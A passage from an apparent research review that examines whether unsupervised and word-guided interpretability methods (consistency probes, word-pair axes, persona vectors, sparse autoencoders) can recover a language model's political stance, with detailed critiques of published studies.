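mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = mean of (s⁺)² + mean of (s⁻)² − 2 × mean of (s⁺s⁻)

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term rewards. The last term increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A direction with high variance between answers therefore tends to do well on both confidence and consistency.

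Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93 percent with both terms, 94 percent with the confidence term alone, and 67 percent with the consistency term alone. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards the leading principal components.

PCA can still fail where CCS succeeds. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after the answer, instead of at the answer itself, PCA's accuracy on the Amazon reviews fell to 53 percent while CCS stayed at 93 percent. The information was in PCA's second component, which reached 92 percent, because something else varied more. They also used a related method of their own to find the directions that contrasted most strongly between the answers in a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The strongest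 direction was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the next one predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time. The same confusion can arise with political questions, since "ban", "cut" and "protect" differ in tone as well as in policy.

### When a model agrees with nearly everything

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that "yes" was correct about half the time. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why this matters. Normalisation is supposed to remove only the difference between the words "yes" and "no". If "yes" is usually the true answer, the average "yes" activation also contains some information about truth, and subtracting the average removes that information too.

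The political equivalent is a set of left-leaning proposals that the model mostly agrees with. Suppose it favours "yes" on nine out of ten. On an ideal agreement direction, the favoured answer scores 1 and the other −1, so the "yes" scores average 0.8 and the "no" scores −0.8. Normalisation subtracts these averages, which leaves the nine favoured "yes" answers at only 0.2 and their "no" answers at −0.2. On the tenth question, "yes" scores −1.8 and "no" scores 1.8. The variance of the differences is 1.44, compared with 4 in a balanced set, so another property can more easily replace agreement as the most prominent one. Weak preferences may even change sign, since a favoured "yes" that started at 0.5 ends up near −0.3. If the model favoured "yes" equally on all ten, every normalised score would be zero. Centring causes the same problem in PCA.

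In the post's experiments, performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80 on film reviews and 10/90 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on solutions to school maths problems. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse, as the argument predicts, but they were surprised to find that training only on incorrect ones did no harm.

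Ready-made political questionnaires may be unbalanced too. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024), which measures models' stances using statements from voting-advice applications, has to correct for unequal numbers of "agree" and "disagree" annotations. Reversing a random half of the proposals, for example by changing a tax rise for the rich to a tax cut, would balance the answers without any political labels. Another option is to use matching left-wing and right-wing statements, such as those GPT-3.5 wrote for TwinViews-13k, a dataset from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). Both methods would make the agreement direction easier to find, but they wouldn't separate it from knowledge of what the left thinks, because a consistently left-leaning model would still agree with exactly the left-wing half.

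### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation targets distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed". It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever depends on the answer, and groups pairs with similar averages. It then normalises the "yes" and "no" sides separately within each group. If all the "Banana" prompts are in one group and all the "Shed" prompts are in another, the added word no longer distinguishes between pairs within a group.

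The table gives accuracy on the film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Labelled probes reached 94 percent with random words and 85 percent with Alice's opinion. The gain did not carry over to a different task. When Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to maths problems, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either method. Laurito and colleagues also say their technique can't separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character it is simulating.

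Cluster normalisation could make the imbalance worse for political questions. It would probably group the gun questions separately from the tax questions, which removes topic as a distraction. But if the model agrees with every tax proposal in the set, normalising within the tax group also removes that agreement, even when the set as a whole is balanced.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, leave the CCS probe as it is and add a check on its output. They pair each statement with an opposite and attach "yes" and "no" to both. Call the probe's outputs a⁺ and a⁻ for the statement, and b⁺ and b⁻ for its opposite. A coherent probe should treat accepting the statement like rejecting its opposite. Their two measures are

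polar consistency = ±½[(a⁺ − b⁻)² + (a⁻ − b⁺)²]

contradiction index = a⁺b⁺ + a⁻b⁻

Polar consistency should be close to zero, and it is negative if the probe scores one statement higher for "yes" and the other higher for "no". The contradiction index is high when the probe gives both statements a high "yes" score or both a high "no" score. If "the state should raise taxes on the rich" scores 0.92 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", and the opposite statement scores 0.14 and 0.86, the contradiction index is about 0.20.

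They applied this to harmful and safe statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion, the probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 percent accuracy in 28 percent of layers, compared with 1.6 percent of layers in the smaller models. They also confirmed that the measures respond to real negation by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average, whereas the two ordinary datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073.

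Some of the statements touch on politics, such as whether feminists want equality or hate men, but the study did not compare left with right. The check would catch the gun probe, which accepts both "the state should ban handguns" and "the state should not ban handguns" and so has a contradiction index of 1. It would pass a probe that follows left-wing content, which accepts the tax rise, rejects its opposite and so scores perfectly on both measures. It would also pass a probe that follows a speaker's view.

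*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method that doesn't use a probe. It searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the method reached 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 63.0 for CCS. However, it produces labels rather than a direction in the activations. It may also have the same problem as CCS with politics, because a socialist's opinions are consistent and help to predict one another, and the same is true of a conservative's.

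### Tests on political statements

No published study appears to have tested whether a consistency probe can recover a model's own political stance. Canavan and colleagues ran the nearest experiments, using LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had a label for factual correctness and a label for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. The researchers gave the statements to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in two kinds of contrast pair. One kind claimed that the statement was left-wing, and the other claimed that it was factually correct. In both kinds, the claim was followed by "true" in one half of the pair and "false" in the other.

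CCS and PCA probes sorted the statements by political leaning when the contrast pairs were about leaning. Even when the pairs were about factual correctness, the probes matched leaning better than correctness. Canavan and colleagues conclude that leaning is the more prominent property in the model. This is good evidence that a left-right distinction can emerge from contrast pairs without political labels in training, even when the pairs are about something else. However, the texts were all political, so the method was not fully unlabelled.

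The result also has two possible explanations. The probe may only detect which side a statement comes from, or the model may treat one side's statements as more likely to be true, which would be closer to a political stance of its own. Knowing which side's statements scored as more "true" would help to decide between them, but Canavan and colleagues used the labels to choose which end of each probe counted as "true", so the scores can't show which side the model favours.

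A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 70B, mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to happen. A good probe would be confident about the maths and give the political claims scores in the middle. Instead, the probes' scores spread about as widely on the political claims as on the maths. So a confident score on a question like the tax question is weak evidence of a stance. The experiment did not test whether the scores favoured liberal or conservative claims, or whether they matched the answers the model gives when asked for its view.

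## Can a few opposing words stand in for labelled data?

Consistency probes can detect tone, topic or a speaker's opinion instead of political alignment, because nothing in the method directs them to politics. Word-guided methods add that direction with a few opposed words, such as "liberal" and "conservative", or a short description of a political type.

### Building an axis from word pairs

To get an activation for a single word, Kozlowski and colleagues put it into five short prompts, such as one asking what the word brings to mind, and average the activations at the last token of each prompt. In symbols, an axis built from ten word pairs is

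a = (1/10) Σ (h(pⱼ) − h(nⱼ))

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the two words in pair j, such as "liberal" and "conservative". A word's position on the axis is the cosine similarity between a and the word's activation. The cosine similarity between two axes shows how closely two contrasts, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad, are related in the model.

Subtraction removes what the two words share, such as being common English words about politics. Averaging across pairs weakens whatever is peculiar to one pair but keeps any difference that several pairs share. Suppose activations had one dimension for ideology and one for party, and "liberal" minus "conservative" came to (2, 1) while "Democrat" minus "Republican" came to (1, 3). The average is (1.5, 2), so the axis follows party more than ideology. Kozlowski and colleagues used such a mixture to build the same axis in a simpler kind of word model,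 with two pairs naming ideologies and two naming parties.

The choice of words also relies on American usage, since in much of Europe a party that calls itself liberal may favour low taxes and free markets. An axis built from these words, like a single left-right label, also places all political views on one line. In Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that their directions for left-wing economics and for right-wing views on civil authority had a correlation of 0.85 in an early layer and −0.17 in a late one. They used labelled statements, but an axis built from words could also mix economic views with views on civil authority if the researcher chose the wrong layer.

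There is good evidence that word-pair axes capture ordinary meanings. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that words' positions on 28 such axes correlated highly with people's ratings of the same words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) made a similar comparison with 360 words and 32 axes. However, these tests used single words, so they don't show that a whole argument about taxes would be placed correctly on a liberal–conservative axis.

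### What a political persona changes

Kozlowski and colleagues used 33 axes to test whether a model's concepts relate to one another differently when it adopts a political viewpoint. They started with the 10,000 most common English words and kept 9,493 after removing function words such as "the" and the words that define the axes. They ran each word through the model under four system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. One told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat, and another as an American conservative Republican. The other two, used for comparison, were an empty prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant. They built a separate set of axes under each prompt.

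The main results come from layer 24 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis with an empty prompt (r = 0.02) and weakly related with the assistant prompt (r = 0.21). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (r = 0.75), while words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" under the conservative persona (r = 0.79). These opposite patterns appeared about halfway through the layers and then grew stronger.

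This change was easy to predict. The system prompt contains the word "liberal" or "conservative", so producing the change requires little more information than that partisans approve of their own side. Some other changes were less obvious. Under the liberal persona, the collective end of a collective–individual axis aligned with "successful" (a cosine of 0.38) and "good" (0.29), while under the conservative persona it was almost perpendicular to both. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", aligned with "conservative" at 0.39 under the conservative persona and at only 0.08 under the liberal one. Neither prompt mentions collectives or hardness, so these changes must reflect broader information in the model about how the two groups think.

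The researchers repeated the analysis on seven more instruction-tuned models and found similar results. The eight models ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of axes under the liberal persona and subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona, which gave 528 differences. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models.

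They also compared the differences with partisan writing. They trained one word2vec model on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and another on conservative ones, with about 69 million tokens per side. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. The differences between the two word2vec models correlated with those in the language models at 0.64 on average, which is good evidence that the personas reflect how partisans write. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the word2vec settings after trying several. Unlike the axes, this comparison relies on labels, because someone had to classify the news outlets, podcasts and email senders as liberal or conservative.

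A persona prompt must do more than add the same vector to every activation, because that vector would cancel when one word in a pair is subtracted from the other, leaving the axes unchanged. Part of the effect could come from where the researchers measured it. At the last token of a prompt such as "what does this word mean to you?", the model is about to answer in character, so the activation may reflect the coming answer as much as the word. When the researchers instead averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt, the differences had nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95) but were about half as large.

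### Steering one concept and measuring another

To test whether these relations affect the model's output, Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis and measured its answers on another. For example, they pushed the activation towards "soft" while asking the model whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad", and recorded the change in the odds of the two answers. They did this for all 1,056 ordered pairs of different axes and averaged each effect over 1,000 words.

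If two axes point in similar directions, steering along one should also move answers on the other. The table shows how well the cosines between axes predicted these spillovers in Llama 3.1 8B, for each prompt used to compute the cosines.

| Persona during steering | Its own axes | Assistant's axes | Opposite persona's axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

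Each persona's own axes gave the best predictions, so the changes in the axes matter for the model's answers. But the opposite persona's axes still gave fairly good predictions, which suggests that a persona adjusts some relations between concepts and leaves most of them the same. Differences between the personas' cosines also predicted differences between their spillovers (r = 0.69).

### Why an axis may not hold under another persona

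Each persona's political axis includes the approval that the persona attaches to one side. In Llama 3.1 8B, the liberal end of the axis had a cosine of 0.39 with "good" under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one. In a simplified space with one dimension for political content and another running from bad to good, the liberal direction is therefore about (0.92, 0.39) under the liberal persona and (0.88, −0.47) under the conservative one. A text full of praise but without any politics, at (0, 2), scores 0.78 on the liberal persona's axis, towards the liberal end, and −0.94 on the conservative persona's axis, towards the conservative end.

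Kozlowski and colleagues tested a related problem by keeping a probe fixed and changing the persona. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. They used an empty system prompt and uncontroversial training material, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. One kind of probe used the whole activation, another used eight sparse-autoencoder features, and a third used hand-picked words such as "true" and "false". Every probe was at least 94 percent accurate on held-out ordinary statements. Accuracy mostly stayed the same under the personas, although the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona.

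On controversial statements, the same probes gave very different readings. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the whole-activation probe gave a median probability of "true" of 86 percent with no prompt and 98 percent under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50 percent for all three kinds of probe. The pattern reversed for actions that conservatives tend to endorse, whose median probability of being "acceptable" ranged across the probes from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one.

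So a high score on these probes seems to mean something like "true according to the character the model is playing". But the character isn't the only influence. Even when the model played a conservative, many conservative claims scored as untrue, and it rarely denied climate change.

Researchers should build and check a political axis under the prompts they intend to use it with. An axis built with an empty prompt may work less well when a company has instructed the model to act as a cheerful shopping assistant, and may fail badly when the model is playing a partisan.

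### Describing a persona instead of choosing words

A researcher who doubts that ten word pairs can capture conservatism could describe a conservative in a sentence or two. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from such a description of a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the method as follows. They write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, in five wordings, and have the model respond to the same 20 prompts under each. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and they discard those that fall short on either. They then average the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses and subtract one side from the other:

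v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Lu and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction for the Assistant Axis. A language model can write the instructions and questions from the description, so the person may need to supply little more than the name of a trait. But a judge model selects which responses to use, so in effect a model does the labelling. If the judge classified every mention of religion as conservative, the vector would partly reflect religion.

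The method's published tests provide little evidence about politics. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, assembled 53 traits, including the manners of clinicians and teachers, but no political positions. Their results suggest that extreme views could be hard to elicit. In their tests, gpt-oss-20b refused to write any responses as an "evil" character, which left one side of the subtraction empty. A model might similarly refuse to write as a fascist, or answer so guardedly that the judge rejects every response. Zeng and colleagues did find that a vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b worked when they added it to the original model.

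A persona vector that steers a model successfully may also not be the only one that can. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors at different points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Different ways of prompting for the same trait also gave vectors that worked but brought out different sides of it. Prompting for "a socialist" and "a supporter of the Democratic Party" might likewise give two vectors that both push answers to the left, without either being the direction in which the model represents left-wing politics.

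### A single pair of words

The simplest word-guided method subtracts the activation of one prompt from that of an opposite prompt and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) applies this to a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. It uses three vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts, including one that runs from betrayal to loyalty. American liberals and conservatives tend to stress different foundations, but steering a model towards loyalty need not make its answers favour any particular tax policy.

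With only one pair, quirks of wording don't average out. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) instead inserts one pair of words into 800 template sentences and trains a change to the model. The two versions of each template differ only in whether they tell the model it is "honest" or "dishonest", and both stop before the model answers. Their activations at the last token are about 95 percent the same, and d denotes the remaining difference.

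Clark then trains an adapter, a small adjustable change to the model's weights, with two settings, +1 and −1. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the amounts by which the two settings change the difference between the honest and dishonest activations. Leaving out a factor that penalises changes outside a chosen subspace, the main part of the training objective is

a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

Training makes a as low as possible. If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.7, a is −0.56, so one setting widens the difference between "honest" and "dishonest" while the other narrows it. Further constraints keep the model's text coherent and require the two settings to move its answers in opposite directions. As with PCA, the result doesn't determine which setting makes the model more honest, so Clark uses a small validation set to find out.

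Clark tested the adapter on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas that were not used in training. The score rises when answers change in the intended direction, and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when unrelated answers change. On Gemma-3-1B, the adapter scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for telling the model to be honest or dishonest and 13.0 for a prompt written by another model. Plain subtraction scored zero. But the adapter also changed 47 percent of the answers to control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, while the simple prompt changed 13.4 percent. A political adapter with side effects this large would be hard to interpret, since a changed answer on immigration might have nothing to do with politics.

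Of the five other values Clark tried, "traditional" was the closest to a political one. The adapter scored 8.3 on it, with a standard deviation of 4.4 over three runs, and the better of the two prompts scored 3.4. The advantage is modest, and someone can be traditional in their personal decisions without voting for conservatives. Honesty steering also worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B, which much of the political research uses, even after Clark tried many settings.

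### Letting the model sort the prompts

In a word-pair axis, the researcher decides which activations go on each side. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, let the model's own predictions decide. They studied gender by asking models which gender a sentence described. They then added up the probabilities of female words such as "she" and "woman" as the next token, and did the same for male words. Each prompt x gets the score

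sₓ = P(female) − P(male)

Prompts that score above 0.05 go on the female side, prompts below −0.05 go on the male side, and the rest are neutral. The female vector is a weighted average of how far the female-side activations lie from the neutral average h̄₀:

v_F = Σ sₓ(hₓ − h̄₀) / Σ sₓ

A prompt that scores 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1. The method computes the male vector in the same way, scales both vectors to length 1 and subtracts one from the other. It needs no labelled sentences, only the two lists of words and a set of prompts in which gender might matter.

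Cyberey and colleagues tested it on eight models. In six of them, projections onto the vector correlated more strongly with the scores sₓ on new prompts than projections onto an ordinary difference of averages did, and in the other two the correlations were about equal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.98 for the vector and 0.84 for the ordinary difference. Removing the projection onto the vector from that model's activations cut its bias score from 0.65 to 0.32, while doing the same with the ordinary difference cut it only to 0.60. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), extends the method to racial bias.

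Neither version tests politics, but the method would be easy to adapt by using word lists that name the two parties. If the researcher asked the model which party a text's author supports, the vector would mostly reflect the model's knowledge of American politics, whereas asking which party's position the model prefers could produce a vector that reflects something about its alignment. The question about preference would work only if the model picked a side. If it answered neutrally, as the post-trained Llama did for Tam, almost every prompt would end up in the neutral group, leaving little to average.

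### Finding the axis doesn't locate the model

Of these methods, only word-pair axes appear to have been tested directly on politics. Like labels, the word pairs ensure that the axis concerns the chosen subject, but they don't show which side the model takes. With an empty prompt, Kozlowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between "liberal" and "good". When they asked the same model about controversial statements, again with no system prompt, it tended to endorse the liberal positions and challenge the conservative ones. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show political indifference, since a model can agree with liberals about abortion and labour unions without treating the word "liberal" as praise.

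The midpoint of an axis doesn't help either. When Cyberey and colleagues applied a gender vector from Qwen-1.8B to a different set of sentences, the sentences' projections onto it still correlated with the model's bias at 0.82, but most had shifted to the female side of zero, including many for sentences where the model favoured male pronouns. To correct this, they had to subtract the average activation of some of the new sentences. A political axis could shift in the same way between tweets and policy questions, so a score on the left of zero wouldn't show that the model leans left.

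A model's response to steering may be an unreliable guide to its political position. If a model already leans left, pushing it further left might have less effect than pushing it right. Over 500 runs in Clark's experiments, steering was often easier in one direction than the other, but only 8 percent of questions showed the same asymmetry across different random starting points. For most questions, the asymmetry came from the training run and not from a stable preference in the model.

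The truth and morality probes came closer to measuring a stance. With an empty prompt, they rated most liberal positions as true or acceptable, which agreed with the model's answers. Training them required labels for truth and morality but no political labels. The truth probe's readings are ambiguous because some of the claims concern facts such as climate change, where a model may agree with liberals simply because the evidence supports their position. This is less of a problem for the moral questions, but even their scores can't be interpreted politically until someone decides which statements are liberal and which are conservative. Kozlowski and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to do this, and they describe its answers as hypotheses about what each side would endorse.

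## What political features do sparse autoencoders find?

A word-pair axis covers only the contrast the researcher thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from ordinary text without the researcher specifying any of them in advance, and the researcher then searches them for political ones. These might include one for taxation, one for abortion and one for the word "senator".

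### How the dictionary is learned

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder takes an activation h from one layer of the language model and computes a long list of feature values f. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

E is a table of learned weights, c and b are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current token. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries for every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The larger ones have about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of values in an activation.

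Training rewards the network for rebuilding activations accurately from few features. An early version minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where a larger λ makes activity more costly. He and colleagues instead keep the K largest values for each token during training and set the rest to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give every feature a threshold below which its value becomes zero, and they penalise the number of active features. All three versions work without labels. But someone has to choose λ or K, and this choice largely determines how many features are active at once.

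The method assumes superposition, where a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because only a few are present at a time. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the model has to represent three subjects: taxes along (1, 0), guns along (−0.5, 0.87) and football along (−0.5, −0.87). A text about taxes gives the activation (2, 0). If the encoder simply projects it onto the three directions, the scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. A text about both taxes and guns gives (1, 1.73), with scores of 1, 1 and −2. The decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which is half the length of the original activation. Political concepts often appear together, as a party and its tax policy do, so a dictionary may separate them less cleanly than it separates taxes from football.

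### Are single neurons already readable?

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether this untangling is necessary. In each feed-forward step, a model computes thousands of numbers, called neurons, multiplies each by its own fixed vector, and adds the results to the residual stream. Researchers had turned to dictionaries partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

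Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Counted this way, roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected to him.

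Anthropic published similar results in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Readable neurons are only useful if there are few enough to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. In each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them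 in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

This work weakens one of the main arguments for training a dictionary, but it doesn't show that a few neurons encode a political stance. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a political lean could be spread at least as widely. Neurons also need interpreting. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained with labels.

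### Who decides which features are political?

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as "a set of linear probes without known labels". People can't read through 131,000 features for every layer, so another language model usually writes the labels. In the procedure described in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), this second model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

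A researcher can then search the descriptions for words such as "immigration", which makes the method word-guided from that point on. Alternatively, the researcher can compare feature activity on texts with known political labels, as *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) does with tweets by members of Congress.

### The "ideological depth" study

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) used dictionaries to compare the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They define a model's ideological depth as both how reliably it follows political instructions without refusing and how many political features its activations contain. They expected a model with many such features to argue either side on request.

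The researchers started with 1,000 two-option questions from a published dataset that marks one answer to each as liberal. They kept 126 for testing and used the other 874 to build steering vectors. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, particularly on contentious social issues, while Gemma usually complied.

Steering gave similar results. With moderate steering in both directions at different layers, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45 to nearly 100 percent, while Llama's stayed between 80 and 96 percent. As Kabir and colleagues steered more strongly in the conservative direction, Gemma chose more conservative answers and did not refuse, while Llama mostly responded by refusing more often. Llama's average refusal rate was between 5.5 and 10.5 percent, depending on the steering method and whether the prompt included an argument.

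They then ran the 126 test statements through a dictionary for each model and found 4,412 features in Llama and 18,458 in Gemma that were active on at least one token. The average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. They also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the features and asked which political topic each statement was about. In 69 percent of cases with Llama's features and 39 percent with Gemma's, it answered confidently that it could not find a topic.

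Finally, Kabir and colleagues set 71 of Gemma's political features to zero. Gemma had refused at most 3 percent of the prompts on any topic before this change, and it refused up to 17 percent afterwards. They conclude that Llama's refusals come from a lack of political features rather than from safety training.

### Do refusals mean that features are missing?

The totals of 4,412 and 18,458 include every feature that was active on the statements, even non-political ones such as features for grammar or punctuation. Kabir and colleagues also report a narrower count of features that were more active on the liberal answers than on the conservative ones. They found 334 in Gemma and 167 in Llama when they measured activity by average strength, and 368 and 157 when they measured it by how often the features were active. By this count, the gap between the models is about twofold instead of sevenfold.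 The count relies on the labelled answers, and it seems to leave out features that are more active on conservative answers, the answers Llama was reluctant to give.

Part of the remaining gap could come from how many features each dictionary allows to be active per token. With the same language model, a 20-token statement can activate at most 1,000 features if the dictionary allows 50 per token, and at most 3,000 if it allows 150. Lieberum and colleagues released several dictionaries for each layer they covered, with different numbers of active features. Kabir and colleagues chose dictionaries of equal size but don't report matching them on the number of active features per token.

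Kabir and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because both dictionaries learned from similar text without chat data. They say the text came from the public collections SlimPajama for Llama and a version of the Pile for Gemma. But Lieberum and colleagues say they trained the Gemma dictionaries on text like that used for Google's first Gemma models. The Llama dictionary also comes from the base model, while the study tested the instruction-tuned model, so the dictionary could miss features that post-training created or changed. Lieberum and colleagues did train some dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Gemma, including one of the right size for the layer in the study. If Kabir and colleagues used that one, only Llama was at this disadvantage.

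*Steering LLMs?* also warns that a dictionary may not list every feature, so a feature missing from it may still be present in the model. Training one dictionary on both models at once, as with a crosscoder, would at least provide a common list of features for comparing them.

Llama's behaviour is also hard to explain by a general lack of political features, which should cause trouble with both liberal and conservative positions. When told to answer as a liberal, with no arguments in the prompt, Llama and Gemma both got the maximum score for consistency. The results of Tam and of Kozlowski and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3.1 8B can represent conservative positions, both in its base version and after post-training. Post-training may instead have made the model less likely to take some positions that it can represent well.

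The ablation is the study's strongest evidence because it changes the model instead of only observing it. But Kabir and colleagues report no comparison in which they removed 71 other features, so the refusals could be a general effect of damaging the activations. They also count any failure to answer as a refusal. They acknowledge that some failures may reflect lost ability, though they say this was less common.

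Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how this kind of damage can arise. In a small Qwen model, they suppressed three features that all seemed to concern philosophical or introspective language. The model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact when they suppressed any one feature, but suppressing all three produced recipes with placeholders where the content should have been. Distorting the activations by the same amount in random directions rarely did this, so the damage depended on which directions they changed. Removing 71 features at once could have similar side effects.

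Most of the features that Kabir and colleagues selected also had little effect on their own. The researchers changed each feature while the model continued the words "In my opinion," and measured how much more likely the feature's associated word became. At least three quarters of the Gemma features scored close to zero. The average score was 0.0024 for Gemma and 0.018 for Llama, although Gemma's strongest feature scored 0.88, compared with 0.25 for Llama's.

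The study gives good evidence that Gemma is easier to steer politically than Llama, but only weak evidence that Llama refuses because it lacks political features. A better test would remove 71 equally active features unrelated to politics and compare the refusals on both political and nonpolitical questions.

### Political features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) selected 29 of the millions of features that a dictionary had found in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured how steering with each one separately changed the model's answers. They included features for left-wing politics, opposition to abortion, political neutrality and the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers. The descriptions of two others mentioned "republicanism", which could refer to the American party or the theory of government without a monarch.

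The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Scores on a general knowledge test held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Several political features had large effects on multiple-choice answers within the range, so the political features are not open to Ronge and colleagues' objection that steering may look harmless there because it has little effect. The table shows the approximate change, in percentage points, as steering increased within this range.

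| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +22 |
| Left-wing politics | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The abortion feature changed anti-immigration answers far more than the feature about immigrants taking jobs, which changed them by only 3.9 points, even though the abortion feature doesn't appear to be active in texts about immigration. The neutrality feature's effect on abortion answers is easier to explain. It raised the anti-abortion share from 32 to 50 percent, which is closer to balance on a two-sided question. Someone who looked only at the direction of the change might have called the feature conservative.

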